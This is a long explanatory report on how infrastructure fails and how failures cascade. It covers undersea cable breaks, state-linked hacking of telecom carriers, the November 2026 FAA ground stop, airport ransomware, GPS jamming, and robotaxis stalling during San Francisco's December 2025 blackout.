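In August, before the Fitburg verdict, Martin also reported that officials in several North Sea and Baltic countries were increasingly confident that the incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, attributes around 30 percent of cable faults, or roughly 60 a year, to dragged anchors, which implies about 200 faults a year worldwide from all causes. A few anchor incidents a year in a busy, shallow sea could therefore be accidental, although some of the captains may still have knowingly damaged cables.

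### Four cables in the Red Sea

The Baltic has many cables close together and land routes around it, whereas the Red Sea is a long corridor that carries much of the traffic between Europe and Asia. At least four cable systems failed there on 6 September 2025. The trade publication Capacity reported slower service in India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and parts of Africa. Microsoft published a notice warning Azure cloud customers to expect delays, and most of the coverage mentioned only Microsoft. Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company, found that other clouds were also affected.

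Rerouting worked fairly well here too. ThousandEyes, another monitoring company, saw negligible packet loss on many of the routes it watches, although traffic took long detours. A city whose AI services ran on another continent would have had slower answers but probably would not have lost service.

Nobody has publicly settled the cause. Kentik and Capacity both reported that a ship's anchor was the leading explanation. Capacity placed the damage in the Bab el-Mandeb strait, but Fortune (2025) quoted a statement that placed failures near Jeddah, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships in the area, denied involvement. Suspicion also formed quickly in November 2026, when a submarine cable serving Pakistan failed a few weeks after Iran had threatened infrastructure in the region. Operators rerouted the traffic, and *Pakistan undersea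 cable fault causes internet failure near Strait of Hormuz* (Haslam, 2026) reported that the cause was still under investigation. The timing alone is poor evidence of an attack, because many cables fail every year.

Rerouting could not fully protect West Africa on 14 March 2024, when an underwater landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cable systems at once. Packet loss increased and delays on measured paths rose by 20 to 30 milliseconds, according to Hestina (2025), also of RIPE NCC. The four systems had different owners but crossed the same unstable seabed, much as two carriers' fibres can share one duct.

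Repairs at sea are slow because a specialised ship has to reach the break, lift both ends and splice them. Arelion expected to restore its Baltic cables in anywhere from a few days to two weeks, according to gCaptain's *Latvia Finds No Link Between Ship and Baltic Cable Breach* (2026). In the Red Sea, Gulf News (2025) reported that one cable cut in March 2025 took about three weeks to repair, which it called faster than average. Another, cut in December 2024, did not return to service until April 2025.

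### What a separate route costs

Digging makes up most of the cost of a new route on land. Suppose a contractor charges €100 per metre of trench. A separate 15-kilometre route from the traffic centre to the data centre would then cost €1.5 million before the city buys any equipment, whereas another fibre in the existing duct would cost a small fraction of that. A carrier asked for "a second line" therefore has good reason to offer the fibre in the existing duct. A city that wants a separate route has to specify it in the contract and require the carrier to report any change to it.

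After two outages in spring 2025 at its Philadelphia centre, which handles flights at Newark airport, the FAA paid for separate fibre routes. It says it now has fibre connections on two paths between New York and Philadelphia, and that it added a temporary satellite link for the changeover. Digging and ships' anchors can't cut a satellite link, but it carries much less data than fibre. It can handle traffic signal timings but not the video from a thousand street cameras.

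Few services justify the full expense of a second cable trench. A city with a few thousand traffic cabinets wouldn't dig one to each, since the controllers can run on stored timings if the connection fails. The emergency call centre is a better candidate. A city can't lay its own submarine cable, but it can buy from carriers that use different ones. Viviers recommends having a choice of carriers and connecting at exchange points in different places.

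However far apart the cables are, somebody who controls the carrier's routers can interfere with the traffic on all of them.

### Spies in the carriers

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group that broke into major telecom carriers in the United States and other countries. American officials uncovered the campaign in 2024. The group obtained records of who was communicating with whom, mostly for people around Washington, and in a limited number of cases targeted particular people's texts and calls, according to an FBI official cited in Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). It also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Defense One (2026). The FBI later counted more than 600 targeted organisations in 80 countries. A joint government advisory quoted in Briefly's *China's Salt Typhoon gang still present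 in critical networks* listed transport and government networks among the targets.

In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Volt Typhoon, another group the US government says is Chinese, had entered the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies assessed that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war with the United States. Some of the victims held little worth spying on, and the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. China denies being behind the hacking.

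For a city, the first campaign is mainly a loss of confidentiality, while the second threatens availability, though it may cause no visible harm for years, or ever. The agencies did not observe the purpose directly but inferred it from the choice of targets and the intruders' actions. The two kinds of access also overlap. An intruder able to copy traffic from a carrier's router may have enough control to stop it, and a change of orders could turn a spying operation into a disruptive one.

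Carriers, experts and officials still disagree about whether Salt Typhoon has gone. AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and other carriers say they have removed or contained it. Experts told CyberScoop that such statements describe one moment and don't account for the many ways an intruder could return. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments and that he believed the hackers were still inside (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). In February 2026 an FBI official still called the group a broad threat (CyberScoop, 2026).

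A bipartisan House report in August 2026 gave a possible reason for the hackers' persistence. Three Chinese state-owned carriers had lost or never received permission to operate in the United States, but they left equipment and network links in place. According to the report, as covered in The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*, these may have helped keep the hackers' infrastructure running. China's embassy objected to what it called an overstretched idea of national security.

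Carriers can't easily prove that they have removed intruders from their networks. They can show that they have closed the entrances they know about, but it is hard to rule out others, particularly when intruders use genuine staff accounts and leave little malware to find. Outsiders have even less evidence to judge by. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, which presents the view of its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, criticises AT&T and Verizon for not supplying documents she requested, and the communications regulator for withdrawing rules it had adopted after the hack. Just Security expects no public after-action report. A city should assume that someone may be reading its traffic, so it should encrypt that traffic itself and have its controllers reject any command that lacks a valid digital signature.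 These measures protect the contents and the commands, but they don't prevent a loss of connection.

The best-documented removal of Volt Typhoon was partial. In January 2024 the US government announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that the hacking group used to relay and hide its traffic. The operation did not remove the access the group already had inside utilities.

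### When software runs the network

Telecom networks produce more alarms and measurements than people can read, so carriers increasingly use AI to handle them. Models group thousands of alarms into one probable fault, forecast congestion and adjust the angle and power of mobile antennas. Some switch off transmitters at night to save electricity. An industry scale of automation ranges from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself. The important step on this scale is when software begins making changes itself instead of only recommending them.

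If a model wrongly predicts a quiet night, it could switch several transmitters to sleep mode just as a large fire brings crowds and emergency crews to the area. People would struggle to get through, and traffic cabinets that rely on the mobile network would lose contact with the control centre.

The worst case would probably resemble the failure of the Canadian carrier Rogers on 8 July 2022, in which AI had no part. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how many routes certain routers passed on. The resulting flood of routes overwhelmed the network's core routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country, and many people could not call emergency services. Engineers struggled to find the cause because they relied on the failed network for their own access. A review for Canada's telecoms regulator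 found that Rogers had first rated the work as high risk, but that a risk-scoring algorithm lowered the rating after the earlier stages went well.

An AI controller could make the same kind of change faster, based on data that seemed to justify it. An intruder could also exploit the controller by altering a carrier's measurements to make a healthy link appear congested. The controller would then move traffic onto a worse link without anyone touching a router. Engineers looking for a break-in would see the controller making changes it was authorised to make.

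The usual protections against bad network changes predate AI. Operators try a change on a small part of the network first, reverse it automatically if service gets worse, and keep a separate access route for engineers. They can also cap how much of the network one automatic decision may alter. A tight cap would limit the damage from a bad change, but it would also slow the controller's response when a cable breaks and much of the region's traffic has to move at once.

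## How exposed are airports and air traffic control?

The Dallas outage stopped flights because controllers lost data that reached them over telecom lines. Aviation also relies on computers and networks in several other places, and the effects of a failure depend mainly on where it happens. A check-in system crash makes passengers late, while a false position in the cockpit can mislead a crew about how close they are to a mountain.

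| Layer | What it covers | What a failure usually does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger handling | Check-in, boarding, baggage, airlines' own scheduling | Queues, delays, cancellations | Paper lists, handwritten tags, spare laptops |
| Air traffic communications and surveillance | Radio, radar and the lines that connect them to controllers | Controllers accept fewer aircraft or stop departures | Remaining radios and radars, wider spacing between aircraft |
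| Satellite navigation | GPS and similar systems | Missing or false positions, false warnings | Inertial navigation, ground beacons, headings from controllers |
| Aircraft systems | Flight controls, engines, cockpit displays | Anything from a warning light to loss of control | Duplicate computers, simpler control modes, the pilots |

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's telecom network carries voice, radar, weather and flight data, according to L3Harris (2026), which runs it. The company has been replacing the network's old copper lines with fibre, site by site. Some sites also get a new router that translates between the older and newer parts of the network.

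On 21 October a technician tried to install one of these routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, but had to stop. He returned on Friday 13 November. A fault in the primary fibre line, which he did not know about, kept the router from configuring itself properly, and he forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages that travelled over a backup copper line and spread through the network. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave this account to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

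The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a rate that an ordinary web server could handle but that overwhelmed the network's older equipment. The agency identified El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, as the possible sources. Radar and radio signals became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and at several facilities that handle airport approaches. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the problem sometimes affected both primary and backup lines.

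The signals became unstable at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. The FAA first stopped flights in the Chicago area, and at around 3:54 pm it halted departures at every US airport, according to AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems*. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations, and controllers guided them down with the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. Critical military, police and medical flights could still take off.

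L3Harris then blocked traffic from the two sites, and technicians disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Departures resumed at 8:15 pm, a little over four hours after the order.

Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack, and Bedford said there was no sign of an AI-related problem (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). People had some reason to ask about AI, because that same week the FAA had announced the nationwide expansion of SMART, an AI tool for managing routes, which House Democrats had asked it to pause in October. SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since 21 September, saving an average of ten minutes each, according to FedScoop's *FAA blames telecommunications issue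 for nationwide ground stop*. SMART's maker denied any connection with the outage. Bedford also did not attribute the outage to the hurried security updates that officials blamed for others that month.

### Who or what caused the flood?

Everyone involved agrees that too many messages overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about why. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre. It says it has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper brand made the new routers, says nobody has asked it for a change and that it believes the device worked as the installer configured it.

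Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, which created a loop of data, and had monitored the network inadequately. He admitted that the FAA should have supervised the company better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, citing possible misrepresentations about testing before installation, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld network logs.

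Each account puts most of the blame on someone else, but all of them could be partly true. Forcing an installation on a faulty line might have exposed an incompatibility that didn't show up on sound lines. The cause matters because the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. If the technician's decision was the main cause, a rule against forcing installations would prevent most repeats. But if the two types of router can't work together reliably, the same thing could happen at another site until someone changes the software or the network design. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the FAA has suspended further installations, which guards against both possibilities for now.

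Senators asked why this installation failed when 68 earlier ones had caused no trouble. Those 68 successes do not show that the risk was low. If each installation had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a flood, the probability of 68 in a row without one would be 0.98 to the power of 68, or about 25 percent. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that would produce about 72 floods over 3,600 installations.

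### How many flights did it cancel?

Published counts of cancellations for the Friday alone range from about 5,000 to 12,462. The lowest, in Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), is as of 8 pm that evening. Military Aerospace gives two later figures, 12,462 and 9,132, without explaining the difference. It takes the second from the tracking company FlightAware, and Travel Noire attributes the first to the FAA.

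The lower figure, 9,132, fits better with the weekend's other numbers. FlightAware counted more than 6,600 cancellations on Saturday, according to Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026), and more than 2,220 on Sunday. The three counts add up to about 18,000, which matches the three-day total that Reuters reported. Hindustan Times' *Over 17,000 flights cancelled as US air traffic hit by worst outage* gives a similar total from two other data companies. Using the FAA's figure of 12,462 instead would give more than 21,000, so the FAA figure probably covers a wider set of flights.

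Some of these flights would have been cancelled anyway. Before that Friday, airlines were cancelling an average of 3.4 percent of US departures, or nearly 900 flights on a day with 26,000 scheduled. At that rate, they would have cancelled about 2,600 flights over three days, so the ground stop probably caused roughly 15,000 cancellations.

A four-hour stop could do this much damage because an airliner flies several trips a day. If a plane can't leave Boston in the afternoon, it won't be in Chicago to fly to Denver that evening, and its next crew may be in the wrong city or run out of legal working hours. Andrew Charlton, an aviation consultant quoted in The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026), estimated that the stop affected about a quarter of the country's 45,000 daily flights.

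Airlines can also cause this kind of disruption without any failure in air traffic control. When Southwest's crew scheduling broke down after a winter storm in December 2022, the airline cancelled 16,900 flights, even though controllers' radar and radios worked throughout. That was almost as many as all US carriers cancelled over that November weekend.

### Ransomware at the check-in desk

Late on 19 September 2025, the day of the Dallas outage, attackers hit MUSE, software that lets several airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. No public evidence links the attack to the outage. MUSE is made by Collins Aerospace, an American supplier owned by the defence company RTX. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that the attackers used ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. RTX later reported this to the US securities regulator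 too.

The attack disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports the most, and Dublin and Cork to a lesser extent. It affected electronic check-in and bag drop, so staff wrote baggage tags and boarding passes by hand and used laptops and tablets where they could. Passengers who had checked in online and carried only hand luggage had a much easier time.

An airport can stay open by working manually, but it handles fewer passengers. Suppose a desk needs two minutes per passenger with the computer and five without it. Checking in 180 passengers then takes 15 hours of desk time instead of six. An airport with no spare desks or staff must accept long queues or cancel flights. Security rules also require staff to keep matching every bag to a passenger who has boarded, which is slower on paper.

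The effects varied widely between airports. Most Heathrow flights operated over the weekend, though many left late. Brussels asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures planned for Monday because Collins had not yet delivered a secure version of the software. Berlin, which also had marathon visitors to handle, was still warning that week of several more days of disruption.

Recovery was slow partly because staff had to repair many machines in person. According to an internal Heathrow memo reported by the BBC, more than 1,000 computers might be corrupted, and Collins had rebuilt and restarted its systems only to find that the attackers were still inside. British police arrested a man in his forties in West Sussex a few days after the attack and released him on bail.

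This attack succeeded against a supplier to several major airports but did not reach controllers or cockpits. For passengers, it resembled an airline's own computer failure, such as the one at American Airlines in July 2026. That failure stopped the airline's departures for less than an hour and did not affect flights already under way, according to Washington Examiner's *FAA briefly grounds all American Airlines flights over IT outage* (2026).

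### Jamming and spoofing

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up and broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver works out its distance from each satellite by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light. It needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

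Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak by the time they reach a receiver, so a much closer transmitter can overpower them. Jamming covers the signals with noise, so the receiver stops giving a position. The crew usually notices this loss of availability quickly. Spoofing imitates the satellites with false timing, which makes the receiver calculate the wrong position or time. The instruments may show no warning of this loss of integrity.

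Much of the GPS interference that airliners encounter comes from armed forces trying to confuse drones and missiles. In 2025 a group of countries around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that interference, which they blamed on Russia, had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the region in the first four months of the year. Sweden recorded 733 cases in 2025 by late August, compared with 55 in all of 2023. The airline association IATA found that the rate of GPS signal losses rose by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. These numbers measure different things and can't be added together. A flight that lost GPS for a minute at cruising altitude counts as affected, though its passengers were probably in no danger.

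Individual claims of GPS jamming also need checking. After European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen flew to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025, the Commission said jamming had disrupted her aircraft's GPS. The tracking site Flightradar24 found that data from the aircraft indicated good GPS quality throughout the flight, and that it landed only nine minutes late.

Crews have several ways to navigate without satellites. An inertial system measures the aircraft's turns and accelerations and adds them up from a known starting point. It needs no outside signal, but its error grows by as much as about two nautical miles an hour. Ground beacons can correct this error. The aircraft sends a pulse to a beacon and times the reply to find its distance, and two or more such distances fix its position. Many runways also have a radio beam that guides aircraft in to land. Controllers with working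 radar can also tell a crew which way to steer.

Some aircraft use GPS to correct their backup inertial system, so a false GPS position can corrupt the backup too. The pilots' group OPSGROUP reported that in September 2023 several crews near the Iraq-Iran border lost reliable navigation this way, and one business jet almost entered Iranian airspace without permission. A false position can also set off the ground-proximity warning, which compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so a crew at cruising height may hear an urgent order to pull up. Crews who hear many false warnings may hesitate to respond to a real one.

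Airports can restore flights stopped by GPS jamming if they have ground-based navigation equipment. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of GPS interference. Approaches there depended on GPS, so the airline suspended the route for a month, until the airport introduced an approach using ground beacons. Beacons cost money to maintain, and many countries have removed some as satellite navigation spread.

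### Could a cyberattack bring down an airliner?

Bad software can crash an aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Nobody had attacked either aircraft. The accidents show what could happen if an attacker gained similar influence over the flight controls, but they don't show whether an attacker could gain it.

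Taking control of an airliner would be hard for an attacker. Airliners separate the flight controls from the airline's data systems and from the passengers' entertainment and internet. Controllers on the ground give pilots instructions by voice or text and can't steer the aircraft themselves. Several flight computers typically check one another or take over if one fails, and the pilots can disconnect the autopilot. Maintenance crews load new flight software on the ground under controlled procedures, so an attacker would probably have to corrupt the supplier or the maintenance process first. Machine-learning software does not fly today's airliners, and regulators are still working out how to approve it.

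Those who take the threat seriously point out that these barriers have weaknesses. In 2016 a team working with the US Department of Homeland Security gained remote access to systems on a parked Boeing 757. The details remain classified, and nobody has shown publicly that the team could have controlled the aircraft in flight. Newer aircraft exchange far more data with the ground than a 757 does. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office knew of no successful cyberattack on an airliner's avionics, the electronics used to fly and navigate it, but warned that growing connectivity was raising the risk.

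False information is a more plausible danger than a remote takeover. In March 2025 several crews approaching Washington's Reagan airport received false warnings of an imminent collision, apparently because of government tests of anti-drone equipment nearby. Pilots train to obey these warnings at once, so a false one could send an aircraft towards real traffic. A spoofed position could mislead a tired crew flying among mountains at night. Either would lead to a crash only if something else went wrong, such as a missed cross-check or a failed ground warning.

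The Azerbaijan Airlines crash of December 2024 shows how easily people can confuse the dangers of GPS jamming and missile fire. The aircraft lost GPS near Grozny, in southern Russia, and later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. But it had also suffered damage from outside, and President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded close to it. Jamming may have made the crew's task harder, but it did not cause that damage.

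There is very little public evidence that hackers could bring down airliners at will. A more realistic risk is that false data contributes to a crash, particularly near a war.

### What stopping departures achieves

The November ground stop reduced the number of flights the system could handle in order to protect safety. On long-distance routes, controllers with reliable radar can usually space aircraft flying at the same height five nautical miles apart. Without radar, they have to rely on position reports and may need to leave ten minutes or more between aircraft. At 450 knots, ten minutes is 75 nautical miles, so a route at one height can hold only about a fifteenth as many aircraft.

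When radar becomes unreliable, controllers can't suddenly spread out the aircraft already in the air, but stopping departures lets the number fall as flights land. By the time Duffy briefed reporters that Friday, fewer than 400 of the roughly 3,500 aircraft were still airborne, according to the Indian outlet Pratidin Time. He said the data had become inconsistent, though the system had not lost all radar or communications. Inconsistent data can be worse than a blank screen because a controller may keep trusting a position that is out of date.

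Most of the remaining risk is to aircraft already in the air. On 28 April 2025, controllers handling Newark's traffic from Philadelphia lost their radar displays for up to about 90 seconds and radio contact for part of that time. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six nautical miles in 90 seconds, about twice the usual spacing near an airport. No aircraft collided, but several controllers took trauma leave afterwards, and the FAA limited flights at Newark for months. A ground stop could not have helped during those 90 seconds, when the aircraft depended on their crews, their last instructions and their own collision-avoidance equipment, which works without the ground network.

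The safe landings on 13 November are good evidence that the fallback worked while some radios and radars were still available, but weaker evidence of how it would work if all of them failed at a busy hour, when aircraft would have to land on limited fuel with far less help from the ground.

Stopping flights can itself create safety risks. Some travellers drive instead, which is more dangerous per kilometre, and patients may miss treatment, which is why the FAA let medical flights continue. The policy also makes disruption easier, because an attacker would only need to make controllers doubt their data long enough to stop departures, without endangering any aircraft. A rule that tolerated more doubt would make such attacks less attractive, but it would leave more aircraft in the air if the data then got worse.

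## How does one failure spread, and why do backups fail together?

Stopping departures kept the November 2026 failure from endangering more aircraft. Nobody can stop all the traffic in a city that way, so a failure on the ground can keep spreading. In a cascading failure, one system fails and causes the systems that depend on it to fail. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components meant to back each other up. The best-documented recent cascade in a city with driverless cars began with a fire in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

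### From a substation to the streets

At 1:04 pm an electric arc in a switchgear cabinet started a fire at the Mission substation, owned by the utility PG&E. Exponent, the engineering firm PG&E hired to investigate, concluded in *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) that an insulating board had most likely failed. The metal arms of a circuit breaker were probably touching the board, and moisture and dirt had probably weakened its surface. The cabinet had a heater to keep it dry, but the heater ran only when both of the cabinet's breakers were open, and one was closed. Seven weeks before the fire, workers had removed an earlier breaker and reported water damage. Exponent found that the marks on that breaker more likely came from arcing, which would mean the staff had misread a warning.

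Protective equipment isolated the first fault within 60 milliseconds, and about 14,000 customers suffered a lasting outage. At the peak, more than 120,000 customers across nearly a third of the city had no power. Exponent investigated only the first arc, not why the outage then grew so much.

The fire department also started late. PG&E notified it at 2:30 pm, almost an hour and a half after detecting the fire, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*, but the city's records show firefighters on their way at 2:18 pm. PG&E's crews could not enter the building until 6:30 pm. The last customers got their power back at 4:31 am on 23 December, according to PG&E (2025).

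Traffic signals in the area went dark, and the timings stored at the roadside were useless without electricity. *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025), from the city's transport agency, SFMTA, reports that city staff connected generators at some of the most confusing junctions and parking officers directed traffic in shifts until Monday. A subway station also lost power, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks failed.

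### Why the driverless cars stopped

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

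In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a response. Waymo does not explain why the surge came then, though it was getting dark and the streets were already jammed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

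Queues can get much longer after a modest rise in demand. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At twelve, the queue grows by two cars every minute, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting and the next one will wait six minutes. The stopped cars also hold up other traffic, which may create more situations that need a human decision. A company can manage with a small remote staff on an ordinary day because its cars rarely need help at the same time, but in a blackout many of them do.

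Axios described the problem as cars losing contact with their remote staff, while Waymo blames slow answers from those staff and does not mention lost connections. With mobile networks down, both may have happened, but Waymo's explanation fits the hours of fairly normal driving before the surge.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, almost two per car. It said some had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that staff or first responders had to move the car in at least 63 cases. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

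### Effects on the emergency services

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The cars still had to get through the same streets to park or return to their depots.

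Three incidents directly affected the fire department. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. The third incident happened at the substation where the fire had caused the blackout. The first crew to arrive there had to move a Waymo so that other engines could get in. This was at about 2:20 pm, hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog cannot explain every stoppage.

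Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, compared with a daily average of 2,785. Few of these concerned driverless cars, but dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor ended up texting Waymo's chief executive about individual cars, according to the trade magazine Mass Transit (2026). Stalled cars also blocked the city's buses and trams in at least seven places, in one case for 41 minutes.

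SFMTA says it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the cars caused and how much came from the power cut, and that staff were too busy to record every incident they saw.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. A Waymo product director told San Francisco's supervisors that the cars no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals during a region-wide outage (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

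This fixes the bottleneck by removing a safety check when junctions are most confusing. The 7,000 crossings are decent evidence that the cars can manage, but Waymo has not said how many of them a remote worker approved. At the same hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. It declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, which outsiders would need to judge how large a surge the company could now handle.

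Fewer requests also won't clear a jam that has already formed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed in a comment that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

San Francisco wants the state to make driverless-car companies write emergency plans, test them in exercises with the city, and share the time and place of every stoppage. The requirements would grow with fleet size. Waymo replied that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the regulator needed to take up in that proceeding. The next generation of vehicles strengthens the city's case. Firefighters have often cleared stalled cars by driving them away, and SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) points out that they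 can't do this with a car that has no human controls.

### More stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* cites a Reuters report that at least 100 cars stopped. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, puts the number at 80 to 100 and adds that other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

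The same article says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as programmed. That is plausible, and one passenger recalled a customer service agent mentioning a network fault. But according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), Baidu had still not published a cause by September, when the cars were already back in some outer districts. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle a lost connection sensibly with its own equipment.

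Stopping in place is a reasonable fallback for a single self-driving car that can't determine how to proceed on a quiet street. The engineers who choose it may not have considered a hundred cars stopping on a ring road at the same time.

In San Francisco on 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service after cars blocked flooded streets, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. Five days later, it paused before the next storm to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early prevents jams, but it also means that nobody can rely on the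 service in bad weather.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Human drivers also make mistakes in a blackout, but different drivers make different mistakes. Cars that run the same software and depend on the same remote staff tend to fail together, as do backups that have something in common.

Suppose a service has two backups, and each fails with probability *q* when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability *q*². For *q* = 0.01, that is one time in 10,000.

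Now suppose that a share *b* of each backup's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room where they stand. The probability of losing both is then about

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes both fail, and the second is the chance that both fail separately at the same time. With *b* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. That is roughly eleven times the figure for independent backups, although nine out of ten failures still affect only one of them. The same applies to the earlier example of two telecom lines that share a short stretch of duct.

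Over 90 percent of the total now comes from the first term, so a third backup of the same kind, exposed to the same shared cause, would reduce the risk only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. If the backups were independent, a triple failure would be a hundred times rarer than a double one. Moving one of the two existing backups to another building might halve *b*, reducing the risk to about 0.00059.

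The value of *b* is hard to measure because double failures are so rare that few operators have enough of them to count. Engineers therefore usually estimate it by judging how far apart the backups are and how much they differ in design, power supply and maintenance. The Mission substation shows why maintenance matters. Exponent found similar contact damage on insulating boards from other cabinets there, so one flaw in how the parts fitted together had been wearing down several boards at once.

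### One update, 8.5 million computers

Software can push *b* close to 1, because every copy contains the same error. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers' Windows machines a small data file for recognising new attack techniques. The file required 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the software read from the wrong part of memory when it tried to read the missing value. The software runs in the core of the operating system, so this error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

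CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Recovery was slow because staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time, often by hand.

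A hospital with a standby server in another building could have lost both servers within minutes if they ran Windows with CrowdStrike's security software. Separate power supplies and fibre would not have helped, but computers running macOS or Linux were unaffected. CrowdStrike let customers keep machines on an older version of the software so that a bad release would not reach everything at once, but that setting did not cover the data files, so even customers who used it were not protected.

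CrowdStrike now sends these files out in stages and gives customers more control over when they arrive. That limits the damage from a bad file, but the last computers to receive a file stay unprotected against a new attack for longer. The organisations whose updates caused outages in November 2026 had chosen to update quickly.

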